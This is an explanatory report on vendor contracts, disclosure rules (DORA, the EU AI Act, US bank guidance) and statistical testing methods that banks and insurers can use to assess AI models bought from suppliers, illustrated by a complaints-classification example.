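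A separate addendum on personal data allows actual inspections, within narrow limits. Under the version in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) accepts an audit only to the extent that data protection law requires it, no more than once a year, at the customer's expense and with minimal disruption. The audit must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as the addendum requires. Where the law allows, OpenAI may supply a summary of its audit reports instead. The customer must make a "reasonable written request", but the addendum sets no notice period.

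An auditor admitted on these terms could ask where customers' messages are stored and who can read them, but not how often the model misclassifies a complaint. In the services agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but it does not guarantee that content will be accurate, and it makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether outputs are accurate and suitable for its use. For financial products, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that output may be inaccurate or outdated and that the customer remains responsible for its decisions.

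The agreement also limits how customers may test the service. They may not reverse engineer it or get around its safety measures. Running old complaints through the model and counting the errors is ordinary use, but a tester who tries to work out how the model was built, or to defeat its filters, may be breaking the contract. The agreement generally excludes claims for indirect losses, but not claims against a customer that breaks these restrictions.

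OpenAI limits each side's total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a third-party analysis, also describes a cap tied to twelve months. Suppose the software company bought its model access on these terms for $40,000 a year, and the 300 missed complaints cost the bank $500 each in compensation, or $150,000 in total. The bank has no contract with the provider, so it can claim only from the software company. To recover anything from the provider, the software company would have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and the provider never promised accuracy. Even if it succeeded, it could recover at most $40,000.

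The software company also holds the rights in the agreement. It may share the provider's confidential information only with its own affiliates, employees, contractors and agents, or where the law requires. The bank is none of these, so it has to ask the provider directly for the security report and has no contractual right to it.

These terms compare with the two regulatory texts as follows:

| Subject | DORA Article 30, critical functions | US guidance of 2023 | OpenAI's standard terms |
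|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding on the financial firm | Non-binding factors to consider | Starting point for customers |
| Customer's inspection | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit | Periodic independent audits, possibly the bank's own | Security reports once a year; inspection only on personal data |
| Regulator's inspection | Same rights as the firm | Contract should provide for it | Audit clauses mention only the customer |
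| Performance | Precise quantitative and qualitative targets | Defined measures where useful | Service matches its documentation |
| Liability | No provision | Cap in proportion to possible loss | Fees of the past twelve months |
| Leaving | Mandatory transition period | Time for an orderly transition | Customer's rights end at once |

An EU bank that used the model for a critical function would therefore need additional terms, as would an American bank that wanted what the 2023 guidance describes. That guidance envisages addenda to a supplier's standard contract, and a large bank may well get one. A small software company that signs up online probably accepts the standard contract, which also affects any bank that buys from it.

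### Reports and certificates in place of inspection

Providers have a sound reason to prefer audit reports to customer visits, because a company with thousands of business customers cannot let each one send a team, and every visitor is a security risk to the other customers. One independent audit can serve them all if it covers what each customer wants to know.

The best-known report of this kind is SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls. An independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria published by the professional body for American accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year, and is much stronger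 evidence.

An accountant testing the complaints software company might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts promptly. She might also pick 40 changes to the software and look for a record that someone approved each one. Every item passes, and the report is clean even though the software misses one in every hundred messages that legally count as complaints, because none of her tests involved reading a complaint. Adding processing integrity would help a little, since it could show that the software handled all 1,000,000 messages. But deciding whether a particular message was legally a complaint is a job for the bank's lawyers and outside the accountant's work.

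A clean security report is still useful. The bank is sending out a million messages full of names, account details and complaints, and it cannot find out by testing the software whether a stranger could read them. The 2023 guidance suggests that a bank consider whether the scope of a SOC report or certificate is relevant to the activity. A bank that follows this advice will record the SOC 2 report as evidence about data security, and will record no evidence about accuracy until it has some.

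ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is more relevant because it deals specifically with AI. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which covers who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks and effects on people, and how it reviews and corrects its work. A certificate means an outside body has found that the system meets these requirements. This is evidence that the company has a process for handling known problems. It doesn't show how well any model performs a given task, and a certified provider may never have tested its model on banking complaints in Spanish.

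Pooled audits are a better substitute, because the supplier's customers choose the questions. Several firms that use the same supplier appoint one team and share the cost and the findings. The EU's detailed rules under DORA (published by Advisera as *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*) allow firms to use pooled audits and pooled testing where appropriate, alongside their own internal audits or an appointed third party, but leave ultimate responsibility with each firm. Banks in one country share a legal definition of a complaint, so they could assemble a common set of messages classified by their lawyers and test the software together. This would be expensive for any one bank's auditors. But a pool asks the questions its members have in common, so a bank with unusual customers still has to do some work alone.

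American regulators and firms have been trying to standardise vendor assessment too. In August 2026 the FDIC was working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify whether bank suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Jaeger's *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (2026) reports that a voluntary organisation called the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council launched in November to streamline assessments of technology suppliers. The proposed guidance would recognise such arrangements as a way for banks to reduce risk, and they could spare small banks much duplicated paperwork. Whether they help with closed models depends on what the standards require vendors to measure. A standard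 that repeated the content of today's security questionnaires would leave the same gap.

### Who can insist on a clause

All of these options require the supplier's agreement. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (May 2026), written with three other American banking and financial-technology groups, reports that banks frequently cannot get the information, audit rights or contractual protections they want from dominant suppliers, especially in cloud computing and AI. The report draws on interviews with member banks and a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, Anthropic, and current and former officials. Nearly all banks rely on a handful of cloud companies and model developers, so they cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere.

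Banks at the roundtable said the detail in the 2023 guidance helped. A bank that wants a vendor's incident reports can point to the passage that mentions them, and the vendor can see that the request reflects more than one customer's preference. Participants worried about losing this support if the agencies shortened the text, and one cited the removal of generative AI from the model risk guidance as an example of a damaging change. The groups asked the agencies to keep the detail, but four months later the agencies proposed removing it.

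The agencies have a case for changing the 2023 guidance, which they regard as overly detailed and prescriptive. They want examiners to focus on material financial risks and violations of law instead of what they call "check-the-box exercises". They also acknowledge that readers took the guidance as discouraging deals with newer technology companies, which may lack a long record or not allow site visits. The proposal would let a bank decide that other factors make up for these gaps.

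The industry's own report supports part of this. Banks told the groups that they felt obliged to spend as much effort on trivial suppliers as on essential ones, and that some examiners treated the guidance as a list of requirements. The report recommends training examiners better and leaving the guidance unchanged. The proposal already states that departing from the guidance should not by itself be a basis for supervisory action, so the agencies could arguably keep the contract list as a reference and still stop examiners from using it as a checklist.

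The weakness of that compromise is that vendors take a bank's request seriously partly because they expect an examiner to ask for the document. If everyone knows that no examiner will, a vendor's lawyer can agree that the list is sensible and still decline. The expectation of an examiner's request creates the burden banks complain about, but it also gives them leverage, so it's hard to remove the burden without weakening the leverage.

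DORA avoids this problem by making the terms compulsory for every firm at once. The legal duty to have the clause falls on the bank, but a provider that refused it would lose critical work across the EU's financial sector, not just one customer. The roundtable's participants did not want to be under the same rules as their European counterparts, and some called DORA overly prescriptive, particularly on subcontractors. DORA is also hardest on the bank when a provider refuses, because the bank would be the one breaking the law.

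The agencies do recognise that suppliers can be difficult. They announced the September proposal together with a statement on how community banks deal with core service providers, the companies that run a bank's central account systems (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The regulators said that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks, according to Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026). The industry groups want more help, and ask the agencies to accept reports from banks about vendors that refuse reasonable requests, and not to criticise a bank for lacking information that no customer can buy.

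It is uncertain how much the contract list helps. The industry report relies on unattributed remarks at a private meeting and gives no figures on how often a vendor gave way because a bank cited the guidance. The industry groups also represent the firms that would benefit from softer examinations. Still, their account suggests that the list helps most with smaller technology vendors, many of which, they found, aren't resisting but don't know what a bank has to ask for. The complaints software company is probably one of them. It needs bank customers and holds the logs and test results, and a page of official guidance might be enough to get it to hand them over. The model provider behind it has much less to lose by refusing, and the same page would probably get the bank only a copy of the security report.

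## What must vendors and model providers tell the deployer?

The model provider in the complaints example has little reason to answer the bank's questions, and no contract obliges it to. To address this, some regulators expect the deployer to find out about its vendor's suppliers, others tell the suppliers what they must disclose, and EU law does both.

### Where the information stops

In the example, the bank has a contract with the software company, which has one with the cloud company, which has one with the model provider. Suppose the provider finds that a new version of its model is worse at recognising a grievance when the writer never asks for anything. It might mention this in its release notes or tell the cloud company, which might pass it on to account holders such as the software company. Someone there would then have to read the notice and decide to tell the bank. Unless one of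 the contracts requires notice, nobody is in breach if the bank is never told.

Information also gets lost on its way from the bank to the model provider. The bank's lawyers know which messages the software got wrong, and they might report forty of them to the software company, which then rewrites its prompts. If the fault was in the model, the provider probably never learns of it.

A bank may not be able to find out what suppliers have promised its vendor. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that banks can face legal hurdles just in asking to review a vendor's contracts with its suppliers.

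### How far a bank must look down the chain

The third-party guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in 2023 calls a vendor's own suppliers subcontractors. The agencies warn that subcontracting further lessens a bank's control, because the bank has no direct relationship with the company doing the work. They suggest steps at each stage:

- Before signing, a bank typically looks at how much the vendor relies on subcontractors, how it chooses and oversees them, and whether it depends on a single one for several activities. The bank should also obtain information about the vendor's binding arrangements with them.
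- In the contract, the bank may want to require notice of new subcontractors, rule some out, or make subcontracting subject to its consent. It may also make the vendor liable for what its subcontractors do, and reserve a right to leave without penalty if the vendor breaks these terms.
- During the relationship, the bank watches the vendor's use of subcontractors and how the vendor monitors them. Where the risk justifies it, the bank's inventory of suppliers includes them.

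Where subcontracting is "integral" to the work, the agencies suggest that the contract might also require the vendor to report the subcontractor's performance against agreed measures, its audit results and its compliance with the law. A language model that decides which messages are complaints is surely integral to complaints software, so the bank could ask the software company for a monthly count of missed complaints and for notice before it switches to another company's model.

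The September 2026 proposal would remove much of this detail, including several passages on subcontractors that appear in the lists of factors the agencies would drop. The guidance would change to say that keeping an inventory of third parties "may be useful", Morrison Foerster reports, and banks could decide not to keep extensive records of low-risk relationships. The Federal Reserve has also proposed a separate guide for the traditional community banks it supervises, and comments on that close on 16 December too, according to Newsroom America.

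Some state regulators expect more. New York's Department of Financial Services told the firms it regulates that they are "ultimately accountable" for cybersecurity risks from their vendors and must assess those vendors' suppliers, according to American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk*. That guidance concerns security, so it would lead a bank to ask whether the model provider protects customers' messages, but not whether the model reads them correctly.

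### DORA's register and its rules on subcontracting

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Supervisors collect these registers. For services that support a critical or important function, the register also covers the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service, and ranks each company by its place in the supply chain. If the bank classed complaints handling as critical, the software company would have rank 1, the cloud company rank 2 and the model provider rank 3. The register records who the suppliers are and what they supply, but has no field for how well a model works.

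The contract for a critical function must state whether the vendor may subcontract the service or material parts of it, and on what conditions. A delegated regulation in force since July 2025 sets more detailed rules. Before it allows subcontracting, the firm must assess whether the vendor can choose and monitor its subcontractors properly. The vendor stays responsible for their work, and must ensure that the firm and its supervisors have the same rights to access, inspect and audit the subcontractors as they have with the vendor. The vendor must give advance notice of material changes to the subcontracting, and the firm can object. If the vendor goes ahead anyway, the firm may end the contract.

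For the complaints software, the right to object matters more than the audit right. A small software company cannot make a model provider open its premises to a bank's auditors, and if it admits this, the bank must either give up the product or break the rule. But the software company controls which provider it uses. If it wants to switch to another provider's cheaper model, the right to object gives the bank time to test that model on old complaints first. Moving to a new version from the same provider is less clearly a change in subcontracting, so a bank that wants notice of new versions should ask for it separately.

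In an earlier draft of the regulation, the EU's financial supervisory authorities went further and required firms to monitor the chain of subcontractors themselves. The European Commission removed that article in 2025 because it found that the authorities had exceeded their mandate, so its decision left open whether firms should do this monitoring.

### Should a bank supervise its vendor's suppliers?

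In their May report, the Consumer Bankers Association and its partner groups ask the US agencies to clarify that a bank need not directly supervise its vendor's suppliers. The bank would still have to judge whether the vendor manages those suppliers well and make sure that expectations "cascade" down the supply chain. Participants at the groups' roundtable generally agreed that direct oversight should end where the bank's contracts end.

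The practical case for this is strong. A bank with 1,000 vendors that each have 20 suppliers would have up to 20,000 suppliers to monitor, nearly all of which have no obligations to the bank. Each vendor chose its suppliers, pays them and can replace them. If every bank questioned every supplier directly, a model provider would also get thousands of similar questionnaires and would presumably answer them all with the same document.

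However, the argument holds only if suppliers further down the chain matter less, which is often untrue of AI products. The complaints software consists of prompts, a screen and some record-keeping built around a rented model, and the model makes the judgement that the bank has to defend. The software company could have an excellent programme for managing suppliers, with a signed contract and a current security report on file, and still know almost nothing about how often the model misses a complaint. A bank that checked only the programme would approve the company anyway.

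The industry's proposal can meet this objection if the vendor's oversight must include testing. The software company can run the model on thousands of classified messages without the provider's help, and the bank can ask to see the results. The trade groups accept that, under the current 2023 guidance, a bank may need to monitor more where a subcontractor is integral to the service. That exception would cover most products built on foundation models, but it depends on a passage that the agencies propose to cut.

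### What the EU AI Act makes suppliers disclose

The EU's AI Act instead puts duties on the suppliers. A company must disclose different things depending on its role and how the system is used. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness but not sorting complaints.

For a high-risk system, the Act requires information to pass along the whole supply chain. Suppose the software company also sells a tool that uses the same rented model to read loan applications and rate the applicants. Under Article 25(4), the software company and any supplier of a component, including the model, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply with the Act. Under Article 13, the software company must then give the bank instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, known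 circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The bank should therefore get an accuracy figure, but the seller will have measured it.

Article 25 lets the parties decide how much access to provide. "Technical access" could mean extra testing through the API or access closer to the weights, and the article also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but using them is voluntary.

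Under the same article, a deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. If the bank began using the complaints software to judge which customers deserved credit, it would change the system's purpose to a high-risk one and take over the maker's legal role. The maker would then have to cooperate and hand over necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, as a careful vendor will do in its terms.

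For the complaints software as it stands, the duty that matters is Article 53(1)(b), which applies whatever the use. A company that offers a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a foundation model, must prepare documentation for firms that build the model into their own systems and keep it up to date. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and must contain at least the items in Annex XII. A longer list, in Annex XI, goes to regulators on request. The two compare as follows:

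| Information | Firm building on the model (Annex XII) | Regulators on request (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Formats of inputs and outputs | Yes, with maximum size | Yes |
| Training data | Type, origin and curation | Also quantity, selection and checks for bias |
| Training methods and main design choices | No | Yes |
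| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes |
| Results of evaluations | No | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Accuracy on a particular customer's task | No | No |

Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most capable ones. The middle column lacks evaluation results. The minimum list in Annex XII covers how long a message the model will accept and roughly where its training text came from, but it includes no test scores. A software company would have to rely on the broader requirement that the documentation explain the model's limitations, which a provider could meet with a paragraph of general warnings.

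The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the duty easier to use. Its model documentation form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. Providers that sign the transparency chapter commit to publishing a contact for requests and to giving those firms further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Providers that do not sign must still meet Article 53 in some other way.

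Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to give the documentation to the software company, even if the software company rents the model through a cloud service and has no contract with the provider. The bank has no such right because it did not build the system, and the right to complain to the AI Office about a provider's failure belongs to firms that build on the model. If the provider marks the documentation as confidential, terms like OpenAI's would stop the software company from passing it to the bank. The bank would be entitled to the documentation directly if it built its own complaints tool on the same model, but banks that buy a finished product often do so because they lack the staff to build one.

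Providers must publish one document for everyone, a summary of the content they used for training. It follows an AI Office template that covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. The summary is more useful to copyright holders than to banks, but a bank could use it to check whether the model was trained on much text in its customers' languages.

Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 25, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, an EU bank buying a tool to rate loan applicants has to negotiate with the vendor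 for the tool's accuracy figures.

### The American rule for health records

The United States has tried a more demanding form of disclosure in health care. Hospitals use electronic records software that can include tools to predict which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In December 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule requiring developers that want federal certification for such software to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use and uses to avoid, how well the training data represent different groups of patients, how the developer tested the tool for validity and fairness, and how often the developer updates it. The rule's definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include language models.

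The rule handles the problem of the missing contract better than Article 53 does. If the records company offers another firm's tool as part of its product, it must supply the attributes. A doctor doesn't need to know who made the tool, because the company that chose to sell it has to get the answers. The developer may have no information for some items, such as tests on data from outside hospitals, but the software must then show that the information is missing. Under a similar rule, complaints software would show a blank next to "tested on Spanish messages", and the bank would know what to test first.

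The duty took effect in January 2025. In December 2025, the department proposed abolishing the source attributes as part of a package meant to reduce the burden on software developers. The duty also does not cover tools that a hospital buys separately and connects to its records, a limit that would matter to banks.

### How much model providers disclose

Outside these rules, disclosure is voluntary, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what went into building a model, the model itself, and how the company distributes it and tracks its use. Companies can submit their own reports, and the researchers gather public information on those that don't.

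In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, thirteen companies averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people are using their models. Part of the fall may be because the researchers revised the indicators and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. Even so, the 81-point gap between the best and worst companies makes voluntary disclosure a poor basis for a regulated firm's records.

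The index counts only public disclosure, so it misses what a provider tells business customers in confidence. It also weights every indicator equally. A bank choosing between two providers could reasonably treat a low score as a warning, but a high score would be weaker evidence, since a company can disclose its energy use in detail while disclosing nothing about how its model handles complaints.

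The financial industry has started on its own disclosure format. In September, Crosman (2026) reported in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* that the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council's idea for describing data and its sources was starting to catch on. The council is an industry-led body that has worked with the government on AI risk, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

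A label of this kind would help most with conventional models. If a vendor's mortgage model came with a note that its developers used loans from three states between 2012 and 2019, a bank lending in Florida would see the problem. A short description reveals little about a foundation model's training data, which are so large and mixed that "public web pages, licensed text, synthetic data" would fit most such models. The bank would learn more from a label on the test data that gave the number of messages, their languages, and who decided which ones were complaints. The software company could write that label without asking the model provider for information.

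Even a willing vendor can find it hard to produce accurate labels. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has updated a standard that asks software vendors to list every component in their products, including borrowed code. Pape (2026) reports in *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels* that two researchers think today's tools cannot produce such a list. The complaints software company should at least be able to name the model it rents, and the bank can ask for that first.

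## What can a deployer learn by testing outputs?

The bank can measure how often the complaints software misses a complaint, a figure it may not get from any contract or disclosure rule. It has the messages, its lawyers know the legal definition of a complaint, and the software marks each message it receives as a complaint or not. The hard parts are choosing which messages to test, deciding what counts as a mistake, and working out how much a good result proves.

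### Building a test from the bank's own cases

The bank first has to define failure, and the complaints software can fail in several ways. It can miss a legal complaint, so that the customer gets no answer by the deadline. It can flag a harmless message, which wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time. It can also draft a reply with a wrong date or another customer's account details. The bank should count each kind of mistake separately, because an overall accuracy figure can be misleading. Only 3% of the bank's messages are complaints, so software that never flagged anything would be right 97% of the time.

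The bank then needs messages with known answers. It could take them from its register of past complaints, but the register holds only the complaints that staff recognised, and the ones they missed are probably the hardest. A random sample of all incoming messages avoids this problem, but lawyers would have to read about 10,000 messages to find 300 complaints. To find weaknesses, the bank can also add difficult messages that it has found or written. It should leave these out of its estimate of the miss rate, because it chose them for being difficult.

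Two lawyers should label each message without seeing each other's answers, and a third should settle any disagreements. If the two disagree about one complaint in fifty, the bank can't measure a miss rate of one in two hundred until someone has decided whether those messages are complaints.

The bank should run the messages through the finished product, with the same prompts and filters that will be used for customers' messages. It should also keep some labelled messages away from the software company. If the company sees every message its software got wrong and rewrites the prompts until all of them pass, the next score on that set will mainly show that the company fixed those errors.

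Because the software can give different answers to the same message, the bank should run some messages repeatedly. Suppose the software flags one borderline complaint on seven runs out of ten. A live message goes through only once, so the software would have about a 30% chance of missing that complaint when a customer sent it. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that evaluators often overlook this variation, and criticises scoring that marks each answer right or wrong. Under such scoring, a draft that gives a refund date one day late and one that promises ten times the refund owed would each count as one error, so the bank should also record how bad each mistake is.

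### Using a model as the grader

Lawyers can label a few thousand messages once, but grading every draft reply would take far longer, so many firms have a second language model grade the first. The grader makes mistakes too, and they bias the result. Suppose a grader catches only half of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It reads 10,000 drafts, rejects 300, and the bank concludes that 3% are bad. If *b* is the true share of bad drafts, then:

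0.5*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*) = 0.03

This gives a *b* of about 4.1%. There were roughly 408 bad drafts. The grader caught 204 of them and also rejected 96 good ones.

To make this correction, the bank needs the grader's two error rates, which it can estimate by having lawyers grade a sample of the same drafts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a corrected estimate with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the samples. When the grader is accurate enough, combining its grades with the lawyers' can give a more precise estimate than human grading alone, presumably because a model can grade many more drafts than people can.

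The correction is only as good as the lawyers' sample. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to make model graders less biased, warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the human-labelled data. If the lawyers' sample contained no Spanish replies, the bank would know little about how well the grader handles them.

Another approach is to accept the grader's verdict only when the grader is confident and have people review the rest. For this to work, a grader that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared ways of estimating a grader's confidence and found that asking the grader to state its confidence worked best. But the scores clustered near the top of the scale. A bank that set its cut-off at 80% might therefore accept nearly every grade, so it should look at the scores before choosing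 a cut-off.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the lawyers find 300 complaints and the software flags every one. The bank has seen no misses, but the true miss rate could still be above zero. If the software misses a fraction *p* of complaints and the test cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

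*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Except in small tests, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 complaints the bound is 0.99%, or about 300 missed complaints a year out of 30,000, which is the miss rate in the original example. Software that misses one complaint in a hundred would pass this test with no misses about one time in twenty.

The number of tests grows quickly as the bank tries to rule out rarer failures:

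| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of complaints | About 300 complaints | 300 |
| 0.5% of complaints | About 600 complaints | 150 |
| 0.1% of complaints | About 3,000 complaints | 30 |
| 1 harmful reply in 100,000 messages | About 300,000 messages | 10 |

The 0.5% row matches the 99.5% contract target discussed earlier. The bank needs about 600 labelled complaints with no misses to be reasonably sure that the software company is meeting that target. A single miss among 300 would raise the upper bound from about 1% to nearly 1.6%, or about 470 missed complaints a year.

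A bank can collect 3,000 complaints if it is willing to have lawyers read about 100,000 messages, or to trust a cheaper way of finding them. Harmful replies are much harder to rule out. The 300,000 messages in the last row are nearly four months of the bank's traffic, and checking the replies at a minute each would take 5,000 hours. A model grader would save most of that time but weaken the conclusion. If it catches only half of the harmful replies and finds none in 300,000 messages, the bank can rule out only a rate of 1 in 50,000 or higher, which is 20 a year. Random sampling also won't reveal a fault triggered by one rare phrase if nobody in the sample used the phrase.

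### When the test cases are alike, or unlike real use

The formula assumes that each test case brings fresh evidence. Suppose the validator has only 30 real complaints and rewrites each of them ten ways, changing the tone and spelling, to reach 300. If the software recognises a complaint about a late refund, it will probably recognise the other nine versions as well. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

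effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each complaint, and *ρ* measures how closely their results are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 5%. With *ρ* at 1, they count as 30, and the bound is 9.5%. If the software passes every test, the bank has no failures from which to estimate *ρ*, so it is safer to count distinct complaints. Running the same 300 messages ten times doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases either, although it shows which messages get unstable answers.

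Unrepresentative test cases can do more damage, because a larger test does not fix them. Suppose a tenth of the bank's complaints are in Spanish and the software misses a fifth of those, but the test contains none. The bank could test 3,000 English complaints, see no misses and put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.1%, while the software missed 600 Spanish complaints a year. The bound applies only to the kind of message sampled, so the bank would have to test Spanish complaints as well. If it tested 300 and saw no misses, the upper bound for Spanish complaints would be about 1%, or 30 misses a year. A sample also goes out of date when customers start to complain about something new, such as a fee that didn't exist when the lawyers labelled the messages.

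### Why benchmark scores are a poor substitute

A small bank may not have 300 labelled complaints, and may rely instead on the provider's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Recent research gives several reasons to doubt that a high score predicts good work on a particular firm's task.

One problem with test scores is contamination, meaning that the questions and answers were in the model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that scores reflect a mixture of memorised questions, real generalisation to similar questions, and sensitivity to how a question is worded. It compares a contaminated benchmark to an exam whose questions the student has already seen. It also warns against using average accuracy to judge whether a model is fit for high-stakes use, where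 how the model fails matters as much as its average. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which also examines contamination, is less dismissive of scores and holds that they remain useful but need further checking before anyone relies on them.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes an approach from psychological testing in which anyone who draws a conclusion from a score has to state the conditions that would make the conclusion valid, and then check them. For the complaints software, the benchmark's messages would have to resemble the bank's, its labels would have to follow the local legal definition, and the model would have to run with the software company's prompts. Public benchmarks almost certainly meet none of these conditions.

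None of this work directly compares many models' benchmark scores with their error rates inside particular firms. The closest study, *Beyond Scores* (2026), tested prediction from one benchmark to another. For 41 models, it estimated a detailed profile of each model's abilities from one set of mathematics questions, then used the profile to predict which questions in a different set the model would get right. The predictions had an average AUC between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the pair of benchmarks. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictions from a model's overall accuracy scored exactly 0.5, because they give every question the same chance of success.

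Detailed results on one task carry over fairly well to a very similar task, but a headline score does not show which cases will go wrong. Two mathematics tests are much more alike than a general benchmark and customers' complaints. Benchmark scores can help a software company decide which three models to try, but the bank still needs to run its own test.

### Testing for unequal results between groups

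A test can also show whether a product treats some groups worse than others. The bank would compare the share of each group's real complaints that the complaints software flags, as with the Spanish messages. Where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an insurance policy, the usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an impact ratio. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job, 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and a firm can break the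 law with a higher ratio or comply with a lower one.

A low ratio can also be chance, so investigators check statistical significance too. The usual test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.7 and *z* is about 2.1, which is significant. If 20 of 40 men and 14 of 40 women advance, the ratio is still 0.7 but *z* is only about 1.4. A firm that hires few people may therefore have too little data to show that its tool is biased, even if it is.

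A vendor can ease that problem by pooling data from many customers, but pooling can hide unequal results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million job applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When each position was tested separately, as US guidelines call for, the study found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, even after correcting for the false alarms that hundreds of tests produce. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model. An employer that relied on the vendor's overall figures could not have known that its own position was affected.

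### What insurance regulators ask for

Group tests suit regulators who cannot see a model's formula, because they can check the results without it. Colorado's written rules go furthest. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers life, private car and health insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, and models built on them. These insurers must have a system to determine whether such data and models result in unfair racial discrimination, and to correct any that testing detects. An insurer that buys a model remains responsible for meeting all these requirements.

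The regulation also offers a way around trade secrecy. When the regulator requests documents about a model an insurer has bought, the vendor may send them directly to the regulator, so the insurer can comply without seeing them. This would have been useful in the 2014 dispute over stress-test models. But the vendor has to agree, and if it refuses, the insurer is in breach.

A draft regulation that Colorado published in 2023 would have had life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates. Insurers would have had to investigate further if the difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points (Locke Lord, 2023). The four-fifths rule instead flags a group whose approval rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. An insurer that approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants would pass the four-fifths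 rule, with a ratio of 0.93, but would have had to investigate under the draft if the difference was statistically significant. The draft would not have required further investigation if the rates were 10% and 6%, even though the ratio is 0.6.

Colorado never adopted the draft. In June 2026 the state reissued a bulletin that excuses insurers from describing quantitative tests in their annual reports until it sets the testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The rest of the regulation applies, so an insurer must list its models, explain how it chose its vendors and have an officer sign the report. It does not yet have to report whether a model it bought approves fewer Black applicants.

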